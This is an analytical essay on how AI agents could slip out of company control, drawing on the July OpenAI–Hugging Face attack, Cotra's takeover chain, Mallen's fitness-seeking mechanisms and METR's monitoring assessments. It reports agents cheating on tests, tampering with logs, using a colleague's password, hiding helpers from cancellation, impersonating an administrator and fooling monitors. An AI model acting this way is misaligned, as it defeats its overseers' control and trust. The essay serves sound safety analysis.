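In Cotra's account, the hidden agents benefit because companies are deliberately delegating AI research to internal agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* defines "handoff" as delegating this research until humans no longer direct, carry out, review or authorise it. The paper cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026.

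Cotra imagines a hidden group of 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents. Adding 100 agents to Anthropic's 30,000 would be an increase of about 0.3%, which might pass for ordinary variation. Adding 10,000 would be an increase of a third, and someone would presumably notice the missing computing power. To stay hidden, a group of that size would need a much larger workforce around it or false records of what the machines were doing.

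The group would also need people to stop checking important work, or to check it with agents the group could influence. The July investigation shows how people can come to rely on work they haven't fully checked. GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for Greenblatt's team, who could check only some of it. Cotra raises the hypothetical that if rogue agents had sabotaged the analysis, the errors might have looked like the model's usual sloppiness.

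Companies can still choose what to hand over. They could let agents write most of the code while people decide which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. Agents that contribute to many projects do not automatically set the company's direction. Cotra concedes that slower progress would also help, because people would have more chances to notice something wrong. But she doubts that even twice as much time would guarantee that they caught a well-hidden group of agents.

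### From an AI company to hard power

The final link goes furthest beyond what happened in the incidents. It requires governments and armed forces to depend so heavily on the compromised company's models that they couldn't replace them in time. Cotra expects competition to produce this dependence, as countries try to keep up with their rivals by adopting AI strategists, AI-controlled drones and eventually robots for manufacturing and construction. If one model ran all of these, the same bad motive could affect them all at once. Patel finds the basic argument convincing but is much less sure of the timing, and says robots and AI workers on this scale may not arrive until the late 2030s or the 2040s.

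Governments have good reasons to avoid such dependence whatever they think about AI takeover, because it would also expose them to foreign spies and suppliers' mistakes. They can buy from several companies, keep equipment that works without AI, and require a person's approval before using force. Competition would weaken these precautions mainly where they slow governments down or cost money. The last link depends on many separate decisions by governments as well as on what the agents do. Agents that controlled a leading AI company could still do enormous damage without getting this far.

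### Mallen's four mechanisms

Cotra's chain is one route to loss of control. Mallen considers more generally how fitness-seeking could lead people to lose control, and identifies four mechanisms, none of which requires an agent to start out with a plan to take over.

| Mechanism | Takeover plan at the start? | Who might plan a takeover later |
|---|---|---|
| Work that only looks good | No | Possibly nobody until a later, more dangerous system appears |
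| Unstable motives | No | An instance that becomes ambitious during its work, and others it wins over |
| Manipulation | Not by the agent | A person or another AI that offers the agent what it wants |
| Seizing control to secure an outcome | No, but the agent must form one before it acts | The agent itself |

Mallen regards bad work as the main danger in the near term. He compares it to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it. An agent that cares about its score will do well wherever people can check the result. Researchers can check capability improvements by running a new model on benchmarks, but judging an argument that the model is safe is much harder. A company that used such agents for both kinds of research could make its models more capable while its safety work only appeared to keep up. It might then build a system it could not control, even though the agents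 that did the poor work never sought power.

The errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis show that convincing but unreliable work is already a problem, though fitness-seeking may not be the cause. Mallen acknowledges that a model may do poor work simply because training gave it little feedback on tasks that are hard to check. He also suggests that if sloppy work slowed AI development, people might gain time to do the safety research themselves.

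The second mechanism starts with an agent whose motives change while it works. This could happen by chance, or because someone gives it an ambitious task that seems to justify large effects on the world. A small cover-up might also require larger ones. Or an agent used to pursuing reward might realise that nobody is scoring it any more and start to consider what else it wants. An agent with a new long-term aim has a reason to pass it on through shared files or messages, because more agents could then work towards it. An agent that wants only its current reward has no such reason, so long-term aims are more likely to spread. Mallen thinks this is the most likely direct route from agents inside a company to catastrophic loss of control, though only "among implausible options".

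The aim might need to arise only once. If it appears in one run in a million and a company completes 30,000 runs a day, the company should expect a case about every 33 days. But most cases would have no lasting effect unless the aim also spread to other agents. If each affected agent passed it to an average of 0.5 others, a case would involve about two agents in total before the spread stopped. If each passed it to more than one on average, the number could keep growing.

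Mallen's real-world example of a spreading trait is Grok, a chatbot that for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. A plan spread to hundreds of agents on the July message board, but it served a goal most of them already had. Neither case shows a long-term aim replacing a short-term one. Mallen also grants that if companies kept training agents on the work they actually do, the agents' motives could drift less, because the agents would have to keep earning reward.

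A person or a more ambitious agent could manipulate many fitness-seekers because what they want is easy to provide. The manipulator could promise an agent a high reward for helping to weaken the company's control. The agent would believe this only if the manipulator seemed likely to gain enough power to keep the promise. Mallen also considers a stranger version, in which agents help whoever they expect to win, without any contact, because the winner might reward them afterwards. He calls this plausible but quite uncertain. The company can counter both by making the same kind of offer, and it already controls the rewards. That advantage would shrink if agents came to doubt that the company would stay in control.

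The fourth mechanism requires agents to be much more capable than they are now. An agent may aim only for a good score, but people can change the scorer, cancel the task or replace the model. A powerful enough agent might secure its score more reliably by taking control than by trusting people not to interfere. Repeated retraining could make this more likely if it removes all motives except those the agent hides well and can wait to act on.

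Mallen himself has doubts about this mechanism. He is sceptical that pursuing reward in one episode would directly lead an agent to take over the world, since its goal is so modest. He also suspects that AIs capable of a takeover might no longer be fitness-seekers. A takeover attempt would be risky, and an agent that can easily achieve its goal without one has little reason to try. The mechanism is most convincing for an agent that pursues fitness over a long period, because people would have more time to interfere.

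### A long research assignment

Suppose a company gives an agent six weeks to cut the cost of training the company's next model by a fifth. The agent has a fixed amount of computing power and may launch up to 20 helper agents. More computing power would let it run more experiments, and more than 20 helpers would let it run them sooner. If someone stops the agent in week four, it won't finish. The assignment therefore gives it reasons to gain resources and avoid interruption, even though the company asked for nothing dangerous.

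In week two the agent asks for more machines and gets them. In week three it uses a colleague's password to access still more machines, and starts 60 helpers instead of 20. This overreach is larger than the billing agent's, but it is still a case of using unauthorised means. Staff who notice can change the password and stop the extra helpers.

In week four, the company needs the machines for something else and cancels the project. The agent might hand over its partial results or argue that it should be allowed to finish. Either would leave the company in control. It would be a different kind of behaviour if the agent treated the cancellation as another obstacle and moved some helpers to machines where staff won't look. Even three helpers running in secret would threaten the company's control more than sixty that stop when told to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from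 Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats self-preservation, meaning resistance to being shut down, as a separate property from reward hacking. Evidence that agents cheat is therefore not evidence that they would resist here.

If the hidden helpers cared only about the assignment, they would have no reason to continue after finishing the research. They might continue anyway if the agent had begun to want success on later assignments too, or if it feared that someone would discover what it did in week four and reject the result. In the second case, the agent's goal would have grown out of a cover-up, even though the agent had no original interest in power.

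The July agents give some reason to doubt that an agent would resist the cancellation to save itself. They planned around the end of their runs, and some volunteers risked ending theirs early. But they also left notes and tools to help others continue their shared projects. The research agent might likewise accept its own shutdown and leave helpers behind to finish the work. Testing whether it resists shutdown would not detect this.

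Mallen suggests reducing such risks by giving fitness-seekers smaller tasks. The company could divide the assignment among several agents, each with one part of the training process and a small share of the budget. Each would have less to gain from extra helpers and fewer opportunities to use them. But the agents would work together less well on the overall goal. Mallen thinks companies might accept that drawback if they saw enough serious subversion from agents with ambitious tasks.

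## Why might the damage stay limited?

Cotra's scenario requires agents that want something beyond their tasks and a company that keeps failing to notice them. People who expect limited damage doubt both conditions, partly because of how they interpret the agents' motives and partly because most of the serious incidents took place in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off.

The argument about motives comes largely from Alex Mallen, who also set out the four routes to loss of control. His Redwood Research essay, published in May 2026, describes three properties that make fitness-seekers safer than schemers: lack of ambition, selfishness and noticeability. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, so it is a useful test of whether real agents have these properties.

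### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

In the classic picture, a schemer wants control over vast resources, which it can't have while people remain in charge. A fitness-seeker may want only a good score, which a company can easily give it. Such an agent would get nearly everything it wants while people keep control, so it would have little reason to take the first step in Cotra's chain.

Suppose an agent values a pass at 1 and a fail at 0, and has a 95% chance of passing if it cooperates. It could try to seize control of the scorer, but it would fail its task if the attempt failed. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95%. By contrast, a schemer that valued control of the whole company at 100 and cooperation at 1 would gain on average from any attempt with more than a 1% chance of success.

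Mallen suggests companies could use this difference to make deals with their agents. A company might promise an agent a high score as long as it appears to behave, which would bring the 95% close to 100% and give the agent even less reason to rebel. He calls the idea speculative. It might make the agent less useful or strengthen any ambitious aims the agent also had.

The July agents mostly fit this description, since they wanted to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to run OpenAI. But many of them had impossible tasks, and an agent that can't succeed honestly has reason to try almost any cheat unless it has something else to lose. Giving credit for reporting an impossible task would have been an easy way to satisfy them, but the test offered none. A modest goal gives an agent less reason to seek power, but it doesn't limit the damage the agent may do when it can't reach that goal.

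Far more capable agents could also reverse the calculation, since an attempt that almost never fails would beat a 95% chance of passing.

### Agents that care only about their own score

Taking over a company would require many actions by many agents. A reward-seeker seeks only the reward for its current task, so two of them working on different tasks would each pursue their own reward and have no shared goal. Mallen expects one would readily report the other if reporting earned a reward. This would make it hard to keep a rogue deployment secret or recruit a newer model. A reward-seeker also has no reason to sabotage safety research to help a future model, because the benefit would come long after its own task ended.

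Selfishness could also make monitoring easier. Companies sometimes use one copy of a model to watch another. Two copies of a schemer share an aim, so the monitor might let the other's attack through. But a reward-seeking monitor is rewarded for catching misbehaviour and gains nothing by covering for the agent it watches. Mallen doesn't expect this to work every time, because the monitor might approve an attack that it thinks human reviewers would also miss.

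Selfishness fits the July attack least well of the three properties. Agents risked their own runs for others, and the one that started the board handed its research to a successor. Greenblatt's team found an agent considering whether to leave behind a script that would report on the scorer after the agent's run ended. "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add," it reasoned. Another agent agreed to try to force a restart of its own environment because others hoped to learn from the result. Its run ended right after the attempt, and the others warned on the board against repeating it.

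Self-interest can explain some of this behavior. The agent that tried to force a restart had little budget left to lose. The agent that invented the reporting scripts dropped a riskier version after comparing the odds. It was more than 90% confident that the flag it already had was correct, and it estimated that the riskier version would help in less than 5% of cases but might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its result. A selfish agent should make the same choice. The behavior of the agent that added diagnostics it knew it could not use is much harder to explain this way.

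Shared habits may explain it better. In *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests), Eryk Salvaggio points out that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times, though about 5% of the attackers ran on a second model. Running a model many times can catch a mistake or repeat it. Salvaggio wants to discourage talk of a swarm with a mind, but his point also weakens the argument that selfish agents will get in each other's way. If training has given a model a habit of helping its peers, every copy will have that habit, even if no two copies share a goal.

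Selfishness also depends on what training treats as one episode. If a company rewards a group of agents for a joint result, each agent can increase its own reward by helping the group. Mallen warns that training agents on real work could have this effect, because each action might earn credit for the success of the whole deployment.

In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026) quotes a conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner remark that the agents never asked OpenAI whether the message board was acceptable. The test gave credit only for flags, so an agent would have gained nothing by reporting another. The agents' silence therefore may not contradict Mallen's prediction that reward-seekers would report one another. A fairer test would give a pass to any agent that reported an unauthorised channel.

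There is also some evidence that agents can care about more than their current task. According to a Reuters report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, one agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal restrictions. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources, and the notes may not reflect a long-term plan. But an agent that cared only about its current task would have had no reason to write them.

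### Misbehaviour that people notice

Mallen argues that a company would probably notice fitness-seekers early. An agent that wants a high score on its current task has to cheat now rather than wait years for a safe opportunity, and it often has no reason to care if someone finds out next week. A company should therefore see plenty of crude cheating before its agents can take over. It could use that evidence to justify slowing down or paying for more expensive safety methods. Some agents might also reveal their motives in an "honest test", which rewards them for doing so.

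The July agents wrote openly about cheating and made almost no effort to hide it from people. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see the recent incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces", and society reacted fiercely. At least one company temporarily changed its plans. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training after the attack.

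But people can notice something odd without understanding what it means. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the message boards for weeks without recognising their importance. Mallen warns that misbehaviour may never look damning enough to make a company much more cautious. People may get used to it if it worsens gradually, and it can look a lot like ordinary obedience.

Agents also appear to disguise themselves sometimes. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. From 26 May, some made edits under a name that looked almost identical to an administrator's, for unknown reasons. One of Reuters' sources also mentioned earlier tests of OpenAI's models in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Neither detail shows a sustained effort to deceive OpenAI's staff, but both make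 it risky to assume that agents will always misbehave openly.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra isn't sure people will get another warning this clear, because future agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down the problem.

Misbehaviour is hardest to notice in agents that want people to keep using their model. Such an agent may hide even other copies' misbehaviour, because the company could withdraw them all if it found out. Companies might encourage this by accident. Suppose a company honestly offers models something in return for admitting bad motives, then withdraws every model that admits to them. The models still in use will include those that didn't believe the offer and those that cared more about staying in use. Noticing misbehaviour therefore helps most if the company uses what it learns to remove the cause as well as the models that misbehave.

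### Switched-off safeguards and a way out

The sceptics who focus on circumstances ask why agents with dangerous skills, impossible tasks and a way to reach the internet were running with so little supervision. They mostly say little about reward-seeking.

The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that OpenAI's test measured the most its models could do without safeguards, not how they normally behave in products. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training. If so, the attack does not show that such training fails. His guess fits the internal research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

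Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute blames OpenAI, where she used to be a safety engineer, for sidelining "very basic engineering practices" that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Salvaggio also traces the attack to decisions by people at OpenAI, such as removing the safeguards and leaving a route to the internet open.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Vivek Haldar is mainly concerned with the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its requests. The agents could alter records of their own actions, which breaks the basic rule that whoever is being audited must not control the audit log. Haldar also asks why nobody was monitoring traffic in and out of the sandboxes, as engineers who run online services routinely do. He would examine the harness closely before looking to the model's alignment for an explanation.

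MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the monitoring OpenAI says would have given early warning of the breach was not running during the tests. The test's design also contributed. The programmer David Spies, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, complains that ExploitGym's creators knew their tasks had unintended solutions but did not remove them. The creators instead added a model to judge afterwards whether an agent had used the intended solution. OpenAI didn't use this judge, but the agents had read about it and spent days trying to fool it.

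These criticisms suggest several measures. Each would probably have disrupted the attack, but none would have removed every cause.

| Measure | What it might have prevented | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for reporting an impossible task | Much of the search for ways to cheat | Overreach on tasks that are possible but hard |
| A separate package store for each agent | The message board and the large joint projects | Cheating by agents working alone |
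| Monitoring of network traffic | Days of unnoticed activity on the internet | Cheating inside the sandbox |
| Monitoring of chains of thought | The breach itself, if staff had acted on the alert | Agents that do not write down their plans |
| Records that agents cannot alter | False entries in the transcripts | Attempts to alter them anyway |

Greenblatt's team found that some agents correctly worked out that the logs they could reach were not the ones that counted, but deleted entries anyway in case it helped. Haldar's tamper-proof records would have protected the investigation without making the agents more honest.

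These measures give good reason to think this attack was avoidable, but it is less clear how long they will be enough. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people in the field had done it for years. In his view, models have now become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Weak isolation did little harm when an agent couldn't exploit it. If Saxe is right, each more capable model will need stronger isolation than the last, and a company that keeps the same standard will gradually become less safe.

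Test conditions are a good explanation for Anthropic's break-ins, which the company judged serious but narrow. However, they don't explain why an agent running an ordinary errand removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

### An avoidable failure or a normal accident?

Khlaaf thinks competent engineers would have prevented the attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues instead that people should expect such incidents and even welcome them. Its main idea comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some accidents in complex technological systems are "normal" because even flawless management can't prevent them all.

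The July attack fits this description in one way, because several faults combined to cause it. But Perrow was writing about accidents that good management can't prevent, and on that point the evidence favours Khlaaf, because OpenAI had let testing continue after the alert in late June.

The essay's stronger argument is that small accidents prepare people for larger ones. In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread far faster than he intended, and he realised he could not contain it. It disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. System administrators, most of them strangers to one another, studied the program through the night and improvised a defence. The incident led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team.

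The Morris worm is a good precedent for a failure that stayed limited. It escaped its maker's control and disrupted a large part of the internet, but the disruption ended and left people better prepared. The worm had no goals, which shows that software can spread out of control without them. OpenAI's agents were easier to contain in one respect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they did not copy themselves to other companies' machines. The models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could in principle have shut the models down.

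Perrow suggested that if a technology will inevitably have normal accidents, society might need to redesign it or give it up. According to the essay, society can also decide that the accidents are less of a burden than a redesign. That is reasonable while each accident stays small, but the two sides disagree about whether accidents with AI agents will stay small.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the attack's limited harm shouldn't reassure us. A patient whose first symptom of cancer is a mild cough, he says, shouldn't conclude that cancer is mild. This reasoning works for cancer because doctors know how the disease progresses. AI agents' skills are clearly improving, but it is much less clear that their aims are growing too. The limited damage in July is therefore weak evidence for either side.

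The essay on normal accidents also notes that the institutions inspired by the Morris worm took until about 2005 to mature, and it warns that people have much less time now. It expresses particular concern about swarms built for attack, because their makers will not publish a report afterwards.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Several of these critics dislike the word "rogue", for different reasons. Moody, writing in Techdirt, considers it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides more important issues. He still takes the incidents seriously, and his article also covers researchers' growing concern and their calls to slow AI development.

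Khlaaf objects that talk of autonomy or intent suits OpenAI, because it excuses the company while making its models sound "extremely powerful and unstoppable". Salvaggio similarly worries that attention to the machine distracts from the people who built it and failed to watch it. Haldar mostly objects to the tone, and would like accounts of such events to read like a crash investigation, without agents that are "giddy with excitement".

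Archer (2026) raises a more philosophical objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra. They argue that fear of rogue AI combines two things that don't belong together, general intelligence and a blind determination to carry out an instruction. In their view, a truly general intelligence would notice when events made its plan absurd and would question it. Language models can't do this, they say, because they are "plot extenders", which continue a story already under way without checking whether it makes sense.

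Some agents' behaviour suggests that Archer and Suhendra's argument goes too far. One agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it judged the activity malicious, and Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Even if the argument is right, it is only partly reassuring. An agent that can't question its instructions may be less likely to develop a new goal, but it is more likely to continue with a harmful plan. Archer and Suhendra acknowledge that such systems still pose risks.

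*On the Loose* describes the agents as having "gone rogue" because no human knew about or approved their entry into Hugging Face's networks. In this sense, "rogue" means acting without permission and implies nothing about the agents' minds or how the episode will end. The damage can therefore stay limited even if the agents are rogue, and someone who rejects the word can still expect serious harm.

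Companies can be responsible for their agents whatever people call the agents, though Khlaaf's concern about blame is reasonable. Kapoor and Narayanan, who put "rogue" in quotation marks, want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, a PBS interview by Brangham (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus went further and called for binding rules on monitoring and sandboxes. He wanted the rules to be updated as best practice evolves, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

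### Why preventable does not mean prevented

Kapoor and Narayanan make perhaps the most developed case that the damage would stay limited. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem and think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They argue that it is better to identify specific dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

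However, they consider keeping capable agents in check an unsolved problem, and disagree with security experts who think it only requires applying 30-year-old security methods. They favour putting additional effort into control, which limits what agents can do, over alignment, which tries to give agents the right aims.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy measures. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The admission about precautions matters most here, because an easy fix limits damage only if companies apply it.

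Other critics doubt that control without alignment would reduce the risk enough, even if companies took control seriously. The AI Futures Project makes this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay.

To some extent, the incidents so far are both an engineering problem and a motive problem, and either better security or better training might have prevented a particular break-in. Suppose the billing company gives its agent 10,000 tasks a month. In 1% of them, someone has left a password within reach, and the agent uses it without permission 40% of the time. That makes 40 unauthorised uses a month. The company could halve that number by securing half of the exposed passwords or by training the agent to use them half as often. Doing both would reduce it to ten, but if the company then gave the agent four times as many tasks, the number would return to 40.

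The two causes can also reinforce each other. Alexander worries that training tasks have flaws like ExploitGym's and therefore reward cheating. If so, better-engineered training would also improve the model's motives. OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat addresses both causes, with separate programmes for security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

It is unclear whether companies will use the control methods they already have. OpenAI has fallen short, and so has the UK's AI Security Institute, which exists to make AI safer but took three days to notice that an agent was trying to deceive real people. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention an attack in which OpenAI agents tried to upload malicious software to a code repository. They want more research on control, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes inside companies to ensure that staff adopt them.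 In July, running the monitors and stopping the tests at the first alert would have helped more than better research.

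## Could today's agents resist being found and stopped?

Hugging Face ended the July attack by cutting off the agents' access, and OpenAI later stopped its own runs without resistance. That is the main reason to call the attack a serious incident rather than a loss of control. An attack that did half the damage but that nobody could stop would have been more alarming.

Agents could prolong an episode by hiding, but they would have to make their activity look ordinary and guess correctly what staff check. They could also survive the response once someone finds them, but they would need machines, passwords or copies that staff can't find or can't disable without too much disruption.

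How easily a company can stop rogue agents also depends on how much it relies on its agents. A company that can do without them can stop them all, without working out which ones are rogue. But stopping Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents would halt much of its research, and a shutdown like this becomes more disruptive as companies delegate more, even if the agents get no better at hiding.

### METR's assessment of four companies

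The broadest attempt to test agents on this point is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In this pilot study, METR assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it running. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.

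METR assessed agents' means, the harmful actions they are able to take, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. When agents could easily check their progress, they finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary, all of which an agent would need to hide from a security team.

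On motive, METR judged that agents might plausibly try to start a rogue deployment. It reached this view after considering its 44 catalogued incidents, the incentives that training creates, and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

An agent's opportunity to resist depends on the safeguards around it. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. An agent planning the same thing would probably have written its plan where a monitor could read it, because the most capable models at all four companies needed a written chain of thought for long,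 difficult reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

It judged overall that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

This is reassuring, but both parts of the second sentence depend on the company already suspecting something. They are less informative about a company that hasn't started looking, as OpenAI hadn't for much of the summer.

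The study also relied on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Companies could redact non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only where it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements, and METR stands by its conclusions.

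METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months, and tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second one by early December, but it has published narrower work on Anthropic. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's own case that misalignment risk was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

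METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. It had much deeper access this time, but it was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but added that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither report repeated the joint assessment of means, motive and opportunity at several companies, so METR's industry-wide judgement still rests on models from before the July attack.

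### Slow to notice, quick to stop

The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of how well people can find and stop agents. The table shows how long they took to notice each problem and how long they then took to end it.

| Episode | Time until someone noticed | Time from then until people stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Message boards in OpenAI's package store, from 12 May | About two weeks | About five weeks, and only after the store had crashed |
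| Attack on Hugging Face's servers, from 11 July | About two days at most | Within the same two days |
| Break-in at OpenAI on 19 July | Less than a day | About five and a half hours until staff began stopping runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test, from 25 July | Three days | Less than an hour |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | About seven months | The run had already ended |

Staff acted within hours of realizing that agents were attacking real systems. The longest delays came earlier, because nobody was looking or because people misjudged a warning, as OpenAI's staff did with the message boards.

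The agents' wider effort in July lasted longer than the attack. Nobody is known to have interfered until Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, more than four days after the first message on the main board.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says OpenAI's models "roamed the internet unchecked" for four days. But OpenAI didn't need a new kill switch to end the July runs. The agents could do nothing about the mass halt on 12 July. OpenAI could have stopped the rest as well, but didn't know it needed to. A kill switch would matter more if agents had moved to machines the company didn't control.

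OpenAI says its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running during the tests. Staff who acted on that alarm could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Greenblatt and his colleagues could not assess OpenAI's claim, because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly and at enormous length. But the alarm in June also came in time, and it didn't lead staff to stop the tests. An alarm that clearly identified the danger, and a rule that testing stops until someone has explained the alarm, might have helped more than an earlier alarm.

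These episodes are weak evidence about whether agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down, because none of the agents seriously tried to. The version of the research model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July showed no sign of having hidden. Still, a company that can lose track of a model by accident would have more trouble finding one that was hiding.

### What monitors caught and missed

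A live monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards and alerts staff to anything suspicious. Anthropic tried both kinds on the three break-ins it has studied in depth. Its usual safeguards against hacking were not in place during any of them.

Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters that stop dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. An offline monitor that reads the chain of thought for sabotage or extreme recklessness also caught two. It missed the case that worries Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model had reasoned that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the action as harmless.

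This weakens a reassuring part of METR's assessment. METR expected the chain of thought to expose an agent's plans, and in this case the transcript did show what Mythos 5 was doing. The monitor failed because it accepted the model's mistaken account of where those actions were taking place. Biased reasoning, which had already misled Anthropic's staff in July, was enough to cause this failure without any scheming. Evidence that doesn't rely on the model's account, such as a record of where its network traffic goes, would be harder to explain away.

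How quickly a monitor reports also matters. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in less than an hour, before PyPI removed it. An offline monitor that worked perfectly but reported the next morning would have been too late to protect those systems, though it could still have helped with the run as a whole, which lasted many hours.

The live monitors' results come from a few incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so they may overstate how well the monitors will perform on unfamiliar ones. METR's findings from the spring were more mixed. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied.

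Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The distinction matters when detection is late. Staff can shut down a hidden group of agents on the company's own machines whether they find it after a day or a month. But if agents had copied a model's weights to somebody else's computers, staff might be unable to recover the weights even if they found out the next day. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills an agent would need to cause harm without people noticing. It acknowledges that these skills may be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow.

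### How harm can rise while overreach becomes rarer

Training can make overreach less common. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, with Mythos 5 as an outlier, and that adding more alignment training reduced it further. But the harm a company should expect depends on more than how often its agents overreach:

expected harm = tasks × rate of overreach × share that gets past safeguards × average harm of each case that does

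As an example with invented figures, suppose the billing company replaces its agent with a more capable one. The new agent overreaches a fifth as often, but when it does, it is ten times as likely to get past the company's safeguards, and it does five times as much damage because it has access to more systems.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rate of overreach | 1% | 0.2% |
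| Cases of overreach | 100 | 20 |
| Share that gets past safeguards | 2% | 20% |
| Cases that get through | 2 | 4 |
| Average harm of each | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $20,000 | $200,000 |

The newer agent is better behaved by the usual measure, but its expected harm is ten times as high. The company could bring that harm back to $20,000 by cutting the rate of overreach to 0.02%, or one task in 5,000, by improving its safeguards, or by reducing the agent's access. If the company instead gives the agent four times as many tasks because it behaves better, the expected harm rises to $800,000.

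The company also gets fewer warnings. Its safeguards stopped 98 cases a month with the older agent and stop only 16 with the newer one. A manager who counted blocked actions would conclude that things were going well.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a similar case. It calls Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rates its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Much like the example, it divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at getting around restrictions, and staff used it more autonomously. Anthropic had also improved its monitoring, but evidently not enough to offset these changes. The update gives no figures for either chance, so readers can't tell how much the risk had grown.

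Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview had no dangerous hidden goals, partly on the grounds that earlier models had shown no warning signs of any. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases. It didn't yet know about another reason for caution, the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's immediate predecessor. The break-in showed no sign of a hidden goal, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the argument less convincing by showing that a company can miss serious misbehaviour for months.

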